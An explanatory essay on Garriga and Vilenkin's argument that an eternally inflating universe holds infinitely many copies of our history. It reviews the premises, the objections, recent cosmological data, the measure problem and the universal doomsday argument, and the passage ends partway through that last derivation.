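# Garriga and Vilenkin's "Many worlds in one": the argument that our history has infinitely many copies

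## What Garriga and Vilenkin claimed

In *Many worlds in one* (2001), the cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin argued that the universe contains infinitely many regions where everything has happened exactly as it has here, and infinitely many more where events went differently. They combined two ideas from physics. The theory of inflation implies that space is infinite, and quantum mechanics implies that a finite region of space can have only finitely many distinguishable histories in a finite time. Vilenkin, a professor at Tufts University, later presented the argument to a general audience in a 2006 book with the same title.

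### Inflation and island universes

Inflation is a phase of extremely fast, accelerating expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second of our universe's history. Alan Guth and others proposed it around 1980 to explain two facts that the older big bang theory left as coincidences. The first is how flat space looks today. In an ordinary expanding universe any curvature grows more marked with time, so the density of matter one second after the big bang had to match a critical value to about one part in 10¹⁶, according to the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield in *The Multiverse* (2026). The second is that the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000. This uniformity would be odd without inflation, because the sky we see in this radiation would then consist of some 10,000 patches that had never had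 time to exchange even a light signal (Qiu and Huang, *Inflation in a nutshell*, 2026).

Inflation removes both coincidences. While it lasts, distances grow exponentially, as e^(Ht), where H is the expansion rate and t is time. The theory needs distances to grow by a factor of e about sixty times, which multiplies them by about 10²⁶ and flattens space, much as blowing up a balloon flattens any small patch of its surface. The whole visible sky can then have grown from one tiny patch whose parts were once in contact. In *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology*, Kallosh and Linde (2025) list ten predictions that observations have confirmed, including that the universe's density matches the flat value to within about one percent. Linde is one of the theory's inventors. Nobody yet knows what drove the expansion, and Butterfield stresses that the data don't settle which of many possible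 mechanisms was at work.

In Vilenkin's explanation of the theory, the driver is a "false vacuum", an unstable state of space with very high energy and repulsive gravity. When it decays, its energy turns into a hot fireball of particles and radiation. Anyone who later lives in the region will call that event the big bang.

The false vacuum decays at random, however, and not everywhere at once. Vilenkin compares it to bacteria under attack by antibodies. If the bacteria divide faster than they die, their numbers grow without limit. Suppose that half of the false vacuum decays in the time it takes lengths to double. The surviving half then fills eight times its old volume, so there is four times as much false vacuum as at the start. More generally, if Γ is the decay rate, the volume changes as e^((3H − Γ)t), and it grows forever so long as Γ is smaller than 3H. Inflation then ends in some places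 but always continues in others, which cosmologists call eternal inflation. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Vilenkin report that inflation is eternal in practically all models. The physicist Mark Trodden, in *Alex Vilenkin*, a review of the book, finds eternal inflation reasonable in many models but not yet firmly established.

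A region where inflation has ended is called an island universe, or a "thermalized region" in the 2001 paper. We live in one. Seen from outside, an island starts microscopically small and keeps growing as the false vacuum decays along its edge. Its inhabitants measure time from the end of inflation at their own location, and the places where 14 billion years have passed since then form an infinite space. Each island is therefore infinite to its inhabitants, even if the universe as a whole is finite by some outside clock.

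### Regions and histories

Garriga and Vilenkin divide an island into what they call O-regions, which are regions of spacetime the size of our observable universe, followed from recombination to the present. Recombination occurred about 380,000 years after the big bang, when electrons and nuclei joined into atoms and the universe became transparent. No light reaches us from any earlier time. Vilenkin puts the diameter of an O-region at 80 billion light-years.

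One describes the history of such a region by dividing it into small cells and specifying what each cell contains at successive times. Vilenkin (2005) offered the infinite repetition of histories as his answer to the website Edge's question to scientists, *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* He said that by a history he meant everything that happens, down to the atomic level.

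The number of these histories is finite because of quantum mechanics. In classical physics there would be infinitely many. Vilenkin imagines moving his chair by 0.9 centimeters, or 0.99, or 0.999, with each displacement beginning a new history. In quantum mechanics, displacements that are close enough together cannot be told apart even in principle. Histories that are too similar also interfere with one another, as waves do, so they can't be treated as alternatives that each have a probability. Only *decoherent* histories can be counted, which are histories described coarsely enough that they hardly interfere.

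Knobe and colleagues illustrate this with a box that holds one radioactive atom. The atom may at some point emit an alpha particle, which then crosses the box. A history of the box records which cells hold the atom and the particle at each time step. The cells have to be larger than the particle's de Broglie wavelength, roughly the scale on which it behaves as a wave, and the time steps have a lower limit too. A finite box therefore has a finite number of histories over a finite time. Vilenkin cites an estimate of 10 to the power 10¹⁵⁰ histories for an O-region, though the argument requires only that the number be finite.

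### The argument in four steps

1. Only finitely many distinct histories can unfold in an O-region between recombination and the present.
2. An island universe contains infinitely many O-regions.
3. The O-regions develop independently, and every history that the conservation laws allow (those for energy and electric charge, for example) has a probability above zero.
4. So every such history, ours included, takes place in infinitely many O-regions.

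Short versions of the argument tend to leave out step 3, as Vilenkin's own contribution to Edge does. But steps 1 and 2 establish only that *some* history recurs without end. An endless series of coin tosses has just two possible results per toss, yet it could contain a single tail. That is incredible only because the tosses are random. If a history has a fixed probability p in each region, the probability that it is missing from all of N independent regions is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. If we set aside any finite number of regions where the history has occurred, the same reasoning applies to the infinitely many that remain. Knobe and colleagues note that an infinite universe with only a few copies of our history is conceivable but has a probability of exactly zero.

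The independence comes from inflation, in which random quantum processes set the initial state of each region. On Vilenkin's account, every possible initial state therefore occurs somewhere. Step 1 is needed because, if histories could differ by arbitrarily small amounts, a perfect match with ours might have probability zero, and then even infinitely many regions would not guarantee one.

Garriga and Vilenkin submitted their paper in February 2001, a few weeks after George W. Bush took office. In their example, Al Gore is President in infinitely many O-regions. The book gives a more extreme example, a planet like Earth that suddenly collapses into a black hole. Since nothing strictly forbids this, it happens, though one would have to search an enormous number of O-regions to find a case.

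### What the claim does and does not include

A duplicate is a person, planet or region elsewhere that matches a given one in all its qualities but is a different individual. You therefore don't lead infinitely many lives, but whatever could happen to you does happen to a duplicate of you. Knobe and colleagues express this with the philosophers' distinction between a type (a kind of thing) and its tokens (the particular things of that kind). In their terms, whatever can happen to a type of person happens to some token of that type. "Can" here refers to physical possibility, so a history that breaks an exact conservation law occurs nowhere, even if it is easy to imagine.

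Garriga and Vilenkin claim that infinitely many O-regions match ours up to the present but need not match it in the future. In quantum mechanics, the same past can lead to different outcomes, so some of the regions that have been exactly like ours until now are about to diverge from it. Knobe and colleagues apply this idea to the past. On their account, infinitely many planets 300 million years ago were exactly like the Earth of that time. Some later had mammals, a smaller share had human beings, and an almost unimaginably small share had a person exactly like you.

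The basic idea was older than the paper. In 1979 George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit argued that if the universe were infinite and roughly uniform, some regions should have histories very similar to ours. According to Knobe and colleagues, Garriga and Vilenkin improved on this in two ways. They derive the infinity of space from inflation, whereas Ellis and Brundrit had to postulate it, and they make the number of histories finite, which lets them speak of *identical* histories instead of similar ones. The second advance is more distinctive. As for the first, Soler Gil and Alfonseca, in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013), still count an infinite, homogeneous universe among Garriga and Vilenkin's assumptions. Each description is partly right, because the infinity follows from eternal inflation, but eternal inflation must itself be assumed.

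### How sure the authors were

Garriga and Vilenkin described their argument in the paper as "far from being a rigorous proof". A year later, Vilenkin told a reporter for Tufts Journal's *Space odyssey* (2002) that the paper was an isolated piece of work, "a metaphysical exercise", and that he and Garriga had no plans to take it further. In 2005 he called the conclusion "rather depressing" but said "it is probably true".

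Vilenkin's 2006 book, *Many Worlds in One*, is bolder than the paper. The philosopher William Lane Craig, in his hostile review *Vilenkin's Cosmic Vision* (2009), quotes its statement that "any history that has a nonzero probability will happen—or rather has happened" in infinitely many O-regions. The book gives little room to doubts. Trodden counted eight sentences on them, in a section called "Some ways out", where Vilenkin offers "a couple of straws" to readers willing to clutch at any. Trodden would have liked a fuller account of the assumptions and of what might refute them. The book uses the same reasoning as the paper. Evidence for inflation had improved in the meantime, which helps step 2, but better observations of the early universe don't make the counting of histories more rigorous, so the paper's caveat still applied. Even Linde, a friendly reviewer who did much to develop the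 theory, wrote in his 2007 review that many of the problems around eternal inflation and related ideas were unsettled. Craig Hogan, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2007), advised readers to treat such ideas as provisional until they are tested against real data.

### Three doctrines it resembles

The title is easy to mistake for a reference to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett. In that interpretation, the quantum state of the universe describes many disconnected worlds with different histories, all of them real. Garriga and Vilenkin's regions all lie in one space, and their argument does not depend on Everett being right. If he is right, there are many eternally inflating universes, each with infinitely many O-regions. Vilenkin accepts Everett's view in the book.

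The 2001 and 2006 papers both call the ensemble of O-regions "unquestionably real", in contrast to Everett's worlds, whose reality is in dispute. That is too strong, because the regions' reality depends on inflation being eternal and our island being infinite. Butterfield remarks that even proponents of the inflationary multiverse agree that it is very speculative, though he has in mind a larger multiverse, in which string theory supplies different constants of nature in different islands. Garriga and Vilenkin need only a single island.

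David Lewis's modal realism is the philosophical doctrine that every possible world exists and is as real as our own. It includes more than any cosmological theory does, because some of Lewis's worlds break our laws of physics. Lewis's worlds also have no spatial or causal connection with ours, whereas the O-regions are enormously far away from us and share a common origin with us. People might even be able to visit a few O-regions, but Knobe and colleagues say this depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the present acceleration of the cosmic expansion. If its density stays constant, nobody will ever get beyond the part of the universe that we can now observe.

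The difference matters most for evidence. Some critics of Lewis object that we could never learn anything about a world with no causal connection to ours. Knobe and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to inflation, because observations made here can support a physical theory that has consequences for places we cannot observe. Trodden is not persuaded. He considers it a strength of science that scientists can answer "we don't know" where no test is possible.

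Nietzsche's eternal recurrence is the idea that everything in our lives will happen again, infinitely many times. Scholars disagree about whether he meant it as a claim about the universe or as a way to think about how to live. Either way, the endless repetition is supposed to make each choice matter enormously. Garriga and Vilenkin's copies are spread out in space, and, more importantly, they do not all make the same choices. Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch a sitcom. Whatever he picks will happen again forever if Nietzsche's idea is literally true. But if Garriga and Vilenkin are right, infinitely many novelists who were exactly like him up to that moment will go back to work even if he watches the sitcom.

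## Whether the premises hold

### Finitely many histories

The count of histories in *Many worlds in one* depends on coarse-graining. Garriga and Vilenkin divide an O-region into cells and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history specifies which bin each quantity's average falls into in each cell. They choose quantities that behave almost classically, such as energy, momentum and electric charge.

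The paper counts only decoherent histories and gives a test for them. In quantum mechanics, a number D(A, B) measures how strongly any two histories A and B interfere, and D(A, A) is the probability of A. Garriga and Vilenkin count A and B as distinct if |D(A, B)|² is only a tiny fraction of |D(A, A) D(B, B)|. Histories fail this test if the cells or bins used to describe them are too small, so beyond some point adding detail does not produce more distinct histories.

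With N_c cells and N_b bins per cell, the number of histories is N_h = N_b^(N_c), so ln N_h ≈ N_c ln N_b. The universe is about 10⁶¹ Planck times old (a Planck time is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), so an O-region's spacetime contains about (10⁶¹)⁴ = 10²⁴⁴ Planck-size cells. For the bins, Garriga and Vilenkin use the example of a field averaged over a cell of width L. If we fix its value more precisely than 1/L (in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant are 1), the uncertainty principle makes its rate of change so uncertain that the value drifts out of its bin within one time step. Planck-size cells therefore have very few bins, and ln N_h is at most about 10²⁴⁴. The number of bins hardly matters because only its logarithm enters, so a field with a range 10⁶¹ times larger would raise the exponent only from 244 to about 246.

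Decoherence probably requires much larger cells. A cell the size of an atom is 10²⁵ Planck lengths across, which cuts the number of cells by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, to 10¹⁴⁴. Even with 10²⁵ bins in each cell, ln N_h is only about 10¹⁴⁶. Garriga and Vilenkin put it below 10¹⁵⁰.

Garriga and Vilenkin also argue that the number of histories is finite without counting cells. Entropy measures how many distinguishable states a system could be in, and Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind conjectured that a region's entropy cannot exceed a quarter of its surface area in Planck units. This bound fails for collapsing regions and for very large regions of an expanding universe. Raphael Bousso proposed a version that may avoid these failures, but Garriga and Vilenkin need only some finite maximum, which they call ln N. The region's space of quantum states then has at most N dimensions, so any complete list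 of alternatives at one moment has at most N entries, and a finite number of time steps yields a finite number of histories.

The bound limits the number of mutually exclusive alternatives, not the number of quantum states. For example, an electron's spin has a two-dimensional state space, and measuring it along any axis has only two possible results, yet the spin can point in infinitely many directions. So two O-regions might be in slightly different quantum states even if their histories are "identical" in the sense that every cell falls into the same bins at every step.

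In *Is there paradox with infinite space?* (2003), Coule doubts that the number of quantum states limits the variety of our lives. His example is cellular automata, grids of colored squares that change according to a fixed rule. With ten colors and blocks of 1,000 squares, there are 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰³ possible rules, far more than the 10 to the power 10¹²⁰ quantum states he allows the observable universe. But writing down a typical rule would take about 10¹⁰⁰³ digits, and by Coule's own figure the observable universe can store only 10¹²⁰ bits. Nobody could ever use most of these rules, so they add nothing to the number of histories.

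Several of Soler Gil and Alfonseca's objections fail when compared with the 2001 text. Contrary to their claim, the argument does not assume that space is quantized, so it is unaffected by their point that astronomers have found no sign of this in light from distant explosions. Its cells are units of description, like grid squares on a map. Garriga and Vilenkin's histories start at recombination, when matter was thin and nearly uniform, so the objection that every history passed through infinite density at the big bang does not apply. Earlier events count only through the state they left behind. The histories also stop at the present, which answers a third objection, that the expansion of the universe might add new bins without limit, as it might over an endless future.

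Black holes are a harder case because matter inside them can reach any density, with negative gravitational energy compensating for it, so the range of values has no upper limit. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore put all densities above the Planck density into a single bin. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that we can't ignore black holes, since the Earth orbits one at the center of the Milky Way and people may one day draw energy from one. But these effects occur outside the black hole, where the cells cover them like anything else. Part of the objection stands, since two regions can count as identical even if they differ deep inside their black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin concede that the single bin is a somewhat "subjective" choice, and they present the entropy argument as an objective alternative.

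Soler Gil and Alfonseca are also right that the decoherent-histories approach is contested. Quantum mechanics does not single out one finest set of histories, so Garriga and Vilenkin have to choose their quantities. In the rival pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles have exact positions at all times, so exact histories vary continuously. We could still sort them into finitely many bins, but "identical" would then mean only "alike to this level of detail". That may be enough for duplicates of people. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that if minds work like discrete computers, through separate firings of neurons, only finitely many sequences of mental operations can occur in an O-region.

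### Infinitely many regions

The second premise is odder, because an island universe can be infinite inside while the universe around it is finite at any given time. The same thing happens in a simpler case, where an explosion at a single point in ordinary, non-expanding space throws out clocks at every speed below that of light. At any given time in the laboratory, all the clocks lie within a finite ball. But the events at which a clock reads one second form an infinite surface. Moving clocks run slow, so the faster a clock travels, the later and farther away it reaches one second, with no limit on the distance.

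An island that forms as a bubble in the false vacuum has the same geometry. The density of matter at a place depends on how long ago inflation ended there, so density can be used in place of the clocks. Surfaces of equal density are infinite and uniform, whereas at any moment of global time the bubble is finite, uneven and growing. Aguirre (2007) points out in *Eternal Inflation, past and future* that general relativity permits both ways of dividing spacetime into space and time. He considers the division by density far more appropriate inside the bubble, where it makes the universe look the same everywhere.

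George Ellis, who put forward the older argument for repeated histories in 1979, rejects this infinity. In *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation*, Ellis and Stoeger (2010) argue that it comes from treating the bubble's origin as a single point. Real quantum processes begin in a region of some width ε. The elapsed time from the central point to every part of an equal-time surface is the same. From a point ε to one side, the elapsed time to a distant part of that surface grows without limit, roughly as √(2εT), where T is the outside time and the speed of light is 1. A process that depends on the whole starting region therefore never finishes spreading over the surface, however small ε is. Ellis and Stoeger conclude that an island tends toward infinite size but never reaches it.

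Ellis and Stoeger's formula is correct, but it doesn't remove the infinite surfaces from spacetime. In the standard theory of vacuum decay, which Aguirre reviews, a bubble starts with a small but nonzero size and still contains infinite surfaces of equal density. To avoid the infinity, Ellis and Stoeger also need the premise that the future does not yet exist. They accept it in their "evolving block universe", where spacetime grows as events happen. Combined with a global time, this view implies that only finitely many O-regions exist at any moment, but if all events in spacetime are equally real, infinitely many exist.

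Coule had made a related objection. He argues that if inflation began a finite time ago, as some theorems suggest, a finite starting region could have produced only a finite universe. He adds that a result that depends on the choice of time coordinate has no physical significance. But the theorems concern the past, and the infinity comes from the endless future. Aguirre even disputes that the theorems show inflation had a beginning. Coule's point about coordinates does count against the claim that infinitely many copies of us exist *now*, and Garriga and Vilenkin note that whether the other histories are simultaneous with ours depends on the choice of time coordinate. But the number of O-regions in all of spacetime is the same in all coordinates, and that number is infinite if inflation is eternal. Even in Ellis and Stoeger's universe, the number of copies grows without limit.

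Holography raises a different difficulty, because some physicists hold that whatever lies beyond an observer's horizon is only another description of what lies within it. If they are right, the other O-regions are not additional places. Garriga and Vilenkin use holographic ideas to support their first premise, but more radical versions of those ideas would undermine their second. Aguirre finds such views interesting, but he thinks we would still need the ordinary picture of many regions to make sense of what we observe.

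### The evidence for eternal inflation

All of this assumes that inflation is eternal. Aguirre describes several ways it could be, including the random decay of a false vacuum. In another, the slow-roll version, the field that drives inflation gradually loses energy, but random quantum jumps push it back up in some places, and these places expand the fastest. The physicist Neil Turok objected that the calculations for this version "break every known principle in theoretical physics". Aguirre replies that the false-vacuum version rests on much better understood physics. He also admits that the arguments for eternal inflation being typical are "fairly hand-wavy". Inflation seems to be eternal in most single-field models, but not in some models with two fields.

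Inflation is well supported, but its most direct confirmation is still missing. It should have produced gravitational waves that left a twisting pattern in the polarization of the microwave background. Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino (2026), in *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, find no sign of these waves and conclude that they are at most about 3.5 percent as strong as the early density variations. Many models of inflation predict weaker waves than that. The Simons Observatory in Chile, which is looking for the pattern, became fully operational in the fall of 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth* (2026).

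Some popular models of inflation are in tension with another measurement, the spectral index, which describes how the early density variations differ between large and small scales. These models predict a value between about 0.957 and 0.967, but combined data from the microwave background and galaxy surveys give 0.973 ± 0.003, according to *Alexei Starobinsky and Modern Cosmology* (2025). Afshordi (2026), in *Sharper Eyes to see Universe's First Instant*, warns that conclusions about individual models depend on what else one allows to vary, such as the properties of neutrinos. Even a firm result would count only against particular models, not against inflation in general.

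The curvature of space bears more directly on whether inflation is eternal. Astronomers describe it with Ω_K, which is zero for flat space and positive for negatively curved space, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All 0k*, explain that a confirmed negative curvature with Ω_K above 10⁻⁴ would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation but not the bubble version. Positive curvature would be hard to reconcile with any kind of inflation.

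The latest data slightly favor negative curvature. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses the galaxy survey of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, gives Ω_K as 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations (2σ) from flat. Chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in twenty. Giarè and colleagues find a similar 2.2σ, which falls below 1σ if they allow dark energy to change over time. The evidence is therefore weak. If it held up, Garriga and Vilenkin could still appeal to bubbles, whose interiors are negatively curved and infinite.

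No such measurement can show that space is infinite. A flat space can be finite if it closes up on itself, and Soler Gil and Alfonseca rightly say that to infer an infinite space we would have to assume that the universe beyond our horizon resembles the part we see. Garriga and Vilenkin's second premise is therefore only as credible as eternal inflation, which is a plausible extension of a well-supported theory.

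Travel to other O-regions is possible only if dark energy does not stay constant. If it fades, there is no limit on how far people could go, according to Knobe and colleagues. The evidence that dark energy changes reached 4.2σ in 2025, then fell to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ after astronomers revised the supernova data, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026). *DESI DR2 Results IV* gives 3.2σ with supernovae and 2.7σ without them, and physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery. If we extend the best-fitting formula into the future, the acceleration ends before cosmic distances have doubled. But the formula is just a convenient fit to past data, so whether anyone could ever leave our O-region remains open, though the argument for copies doesn't depend on the answer.

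### From repetition to copies

The two premises guarantee only that *some* history recurs without end, as the coin-toss example showed. For ours to do so, its probability must not shrink too fast from one region to the next. If the probabilities in successive independent regions are p₁, p₂, p₃, …, the chance that our history occurs in none of them is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is zero if the probabilities add up to infinity. If they were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, they would add up to only 1, and our history would have a 29 percent chance of never occurring. If the probability in every region is at least some fixed number above zero, the sum is infinite, and our history recurs infinitely often with probability 1.

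Inflation gives our history a minimum probability in every O-region. According to Knobe and colleagues, the state of a region when inflation ends does not depend on how long the region inflated, so all O-regions start with the same odds. We also have reason to think that the odds of our history are above zero, because it happened, and an outcome on a finite list cannot happen if its probability is zero.

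As for independence, Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge that neighboring regions share some large-scale features of the microwave sky. They suggest considering only regions that are far apart, of which there are still infinitely many. The correlation would be more serious if some early event fixed a feature across the entire island. That could rule out some histories throughout the island, but not ours, which occurred in a region with that feature. The claim that our history repeats is therefore safer than the claim that every possible history occurs.

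We can also estimate the distance to the nearest copy of our O-region. If there are 10¹⁴⁴ atomic cells with only two or three distinguishable values each, ln N_h is near 10¹⁴⁴. If we also assume for simplicity that all histories are equally likely, we would have to search about N_h regions to find a match. In flat space the number of regions within a given distance grows as the cube of that distance, so the distance to the nearest copy, measured in region-widths, is about the cube root of N_h, or roughly 10 to the power 10¹⁴³. Using millimeters instead would add only about 30 to the exponent.

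The distance to the nearest copy depends heavily on the shape of space. In a negatively curved island, volume grows exponentially with distance, and the same count puts the nearest copy only about 10¹⁴⁴ curvature radii away. Real histories are not equally likely, so a common kind of history would have a nearer copy than a freakish one. A copy of the Earth alone would be much closer than a copy of everything we can see, because far fewer cells would have to match.

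## What the copies imply about our place among observers

### Fractions of infinite sets

In a finite universe, we could calculate the fraction of civilizations like ours that survive for millions of years by dividing the number of survivors by the total. If Garriga and Vilenkin are right, both numbers are infinite, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

Vilenkin (2013), in *Global Structure of the Multiverse and the Measure Problem*, uses whole numbers to illustrate the problem. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., half of any long initial stretch is even. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., only a third of any long initial stretch is even, and other orders can give any fraction. For whole numbers, we avoid the problem by insisting on their natural order.

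Knobe and colleagues propose a natural order for places. They take the fraction of planets that have life within a finite sphere, and define the frequency of life as the limit of that fraction as the sphere's radius grows. They hold that the limit is the same wherever we center the sphere.

This is plausible inside one island universe. All regions start with the same probabilities and distant ones are independent, so the ratio should settle down as the share of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. The rearranged list of numbers gives a strange answer only because we chose each number according to whether it was even, whereas a growing sphere takes in regions regardless of their contents. In a negatively curved island, most of a large sphere's volume lies near its surface, so moving the center swaps a sizable share of the regions for others. The limit still stays the same, because the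 new regions are as random as the old ones. Knobe and colleagues conclude that an event with quantum probability x also has frequency x. The question about civilizations therefore has an answer, though nobody knows it.

### The measure problem

Spheres inside one island never reach another, so we cannot use them to find how common different kinds of island are. That requires a measure, a rule for assigning relative frequencies to kinds of event when there are infinitely many of each. An obvious rule is to count the events before some time t and then let t grow, but the result depends on the choice of time coordinate, and general relativity has no preferred one. The fastest-inflating regions dominate exponentially if t is the time shown by clocks that drift along with the expansion, but not if t is the amount of expansion itself. This difference remains however large t gets. As Vilenkin explains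 in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), the volume grows exponentially, so most events always lie close to the cutoff at t.

A cutoff also has strange effects on ordinary probabilities. Suppose that people all over the universe toss a fair coin and then sleep, briefly after heads and for a very long time after tails. If the number of sleepers grows tenfold in the time by which the long sleep exceeds the short one, then ten times as many short sleepers as long sleepers wake before the cutoff, however late we set it. On waking, you should apparently be 10/11 sure that the coin landed heads, even though you knew it was fair. Vilenkin reports that Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin regard this as a harmless peculiarity of eternal inflation. But Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argued that it violates requirements that any definition of probability should meet.

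Garriga and Vilenkin tried to avoid cutoffs by following one imaginary "watcher" through an endless series of regions and counting events in the order the watcher meets them. This works only if collapsing regions bounce back into expansion instead of ending in a singularity, which is a conjecture. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) treats rival measures as different prior beliefs about when inflation began and in which vacuum. That makes the disagreement clearer, but we still have to choose the priors.

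Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls the problem unsolved and illustrates it with Boltzmann brains. A universe whose expansion keeps accelerating eventually becomes empty but retains a tiny temperature, and over immense times random fluctuations should produce brains with false memories. In any one region, ordinary observers are finite in number and live early, while these Boltzmann brains keep appearing forever. If we simply count observers, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. The sphere rule doesn't help, because it orders places but not times.

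Predictions about what observers typically see depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) examines models meant to explain how black holes formed in the early universe. If we weight regions by volume, these models predict that observers should typically see a very uneven universe, which we do not see. Physicists also rely on volume weighting to argue that inflation starts easily, since rare inflating patches soon make up most of the volume, so rejecting it would weaken that argument. According to the paper, the measure problem is milder when all regions end up in the same vacuum.

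In *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026), the way of counting even determines whether eternal inflation is allowed under the conjecture that inflation always stops before it stretches lengths shorter than the Planck length to cosmic size. If we count along the path of a single observer, a false vacuum can inflate eternally without violating the conjecture, because that observer's patch very probably decays soon enough. If we count by volume, eternal inflation violates the conjecture. The volume weighting in *Logarithmic gravity from a very slow roll limit of inflation* (2026) works for ordinary inflation but breaks down when inflation is eternal. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists the measure problem among the reasons that eternal inflation weakens inflation's predictive power.

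Researchers have made some progress on the physics that any measure needs as input. The standard theory of how one vacuum turns into another is hard to apply to a small bubble that forms in a large, old universe. Coudarchet, Freivogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time*, worked out that case separately and got the standard rates. We still need a rule for counting what is in the bubbles, which the formation rates don't provide.

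### Quantum probability as uncertainty about location

Knobe and colleagues take quantum probabilities as given and infer frequencies among the copies. In *Born in an Infinite Universe*, Aguirre and Tegmark (2012) instead try to derive the probabilities from the frequencies. They set the measure problem aside and consider a single infinite, uniform island. However, they note that some measures designed for the whole multiverse would also give some places within an island more weight than others.

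Suppose an experimenter prepares an electron so that a measurement of its spin has probability p of giving "up". Ordinarily we get p from the Born rule, by squaring the size of the relevant part of the quantum state. In an infinite island, infinitely many indistinguishable experimenters prepare the same experiment. The joint quantum state of N such experiments has 2^N terms, one for every possible list of results. Aguirre and Tegmark show that the terms in which the fraction of "up" results differs from p by more than ε have a total squared size of at most 2e^(−2ε²N). With a million copies and ε = 0.01, this bound is less than 10⁻⁸⁶, and it goes to zero as N grows.

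If we discard this vanishing part, then in every remaining term a fraction p of the experimenters see "up". An experimenter is then uncertain only about which copy she is. The result also helps with an awkward feature of Everett's many worlds. If p is 0.001 and someone repeats the measurement ten times, most of the 1,024 branches contain roughly equal numbers of "up" and "down". Everettians have to say that the observers in those branches are less real. With infinitely many copies in space, we can instead treat all the observers as equally real and take the probability of a result to be the fraction of copies who see it.

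Aguirre and Tegmark's argument is weakest where it discards part of the state because its squared size is zero. The Born rule uses squared size to measure probability, and without that rule it is not obvious why a part of size zero should be ignored. In the infinite limit each term also has size zero, so they have to group the terms before discarding any. They acknowledge replacing the usual assumption about probabilities with the assumption that parts of size zero can be discarded. This is weaker than the full Born rule, which is an achievement, but the probabilities do not come from counting alone.

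### The classic doomsday argument

If you do not know which copy you are, you may try to work out where you are likely to be. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the actual observers in your reference class, those you count as relevantly like yourself. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) discusses why cosmology needs such a principle. In an infinite universe, someone makes nearly every possible observation, so we can test a theory only by asking which observations would be typical if it were true.

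The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie used such reasoning to argue that humanity will probably die out soon. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, explains their argument with an urn that holds either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You consider both equally likely, then draw one ball and get number 7. This draw is 100,000 times more likely if the urn holds ten balls, so you should be about 99.999 percent sure that it does.

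The same argument works with people in place of the balls, numbered in order of birth. Your number is around 70 billion. Suppose humanity will total either 10¹¹ people, and die out within a few centuries, or 10¹⁶ people. The large total is again 100,000 times the small one, so if you began with even odds, you should now be 99.999 percent sure that humanity will die out soon. In general, if a long-lived civilization has R times as many people as a short-lived one, an even chance of long survival falls to 1/(R + 1).

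### How duplicates cancel it

The classic doomsday argument considers only our own civilization. But if the universe contains infinitely many civilizations, people who could not tell their situation from yours live in civilizations of every lifespan. Knobe and colleagues point out that you might be any of these people.

Suppose that half of all civilizations are long-lived and that these hold 1,000 times as many people as the others. Before you know when you were born, the probability that you are in a short-lived civilization is 1/1001. Both kinds of civilization have the same number of early people, so learning that you were born early raises the probability to 1/2, the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived. This update exactly cancels the effect of long-lived civilizations having more people.

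Gerig accepts the arithmetic but finds the example unhelpful because its premise contains the answer. If you know that half of all civilizations are short-lived, you should give your own an even chance of being short-lived, just as you should expect heads half the time from a coin you know to be fair. But we don't know the fraction, and our early position may be evidence about it.

### The universal doomsday argument

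In 2006, Knobe and colleagues introduced the universal doomsday argument, which is based on that evidence. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly everyone would live late in one of them. We do not, so long-lived civilizations are probably rare everywhere. We have no reason to think we are an exception, so our own civilization is unlikely to last long.

Gerig found a mistake in their first formulation. They applied Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, directly to the frequency of short-lived civilizations. In one part of the formula "short-lived" described a civilization chosen at random, and in another it described ours. In the example with even odds, we assumed that exactly half of civilizations are short-lived, yet their formula would raise that fraction to 1000/1001 as soon as one person learned her birth rank. Gerig instead revises our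 confidence in *theories* about the frequency, and he agrees with the conclusion once the argument takes this form.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out the corrected version. They assume that the fraction of long-lived civilizations, f, is well defined, so they too rely on a solution to the problem of counting in an infinite universe. If a short-lived civilization has n people, a long-lived one has Rn, and the average is

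n(1 − f) + Rnf = n[1 + f(R − 1)].

Every civilization, whether short-lived or long-lived, has n people in an early position like ours. Call the fact that we are in such a position D. The probability that a random person finds D is n divided by the average, so

P(D|f) = 1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

If R is a million, this probability is 1 when no civilizations are long-lived, about one half when one in a million is, and about two in a million when half are. Our position is therefore strong evidence that f is small. To find our chance of long survival, we multiply our prior confidence in each value of f by P(D|f), rescale the products to total 1, and use them as weights to average f.

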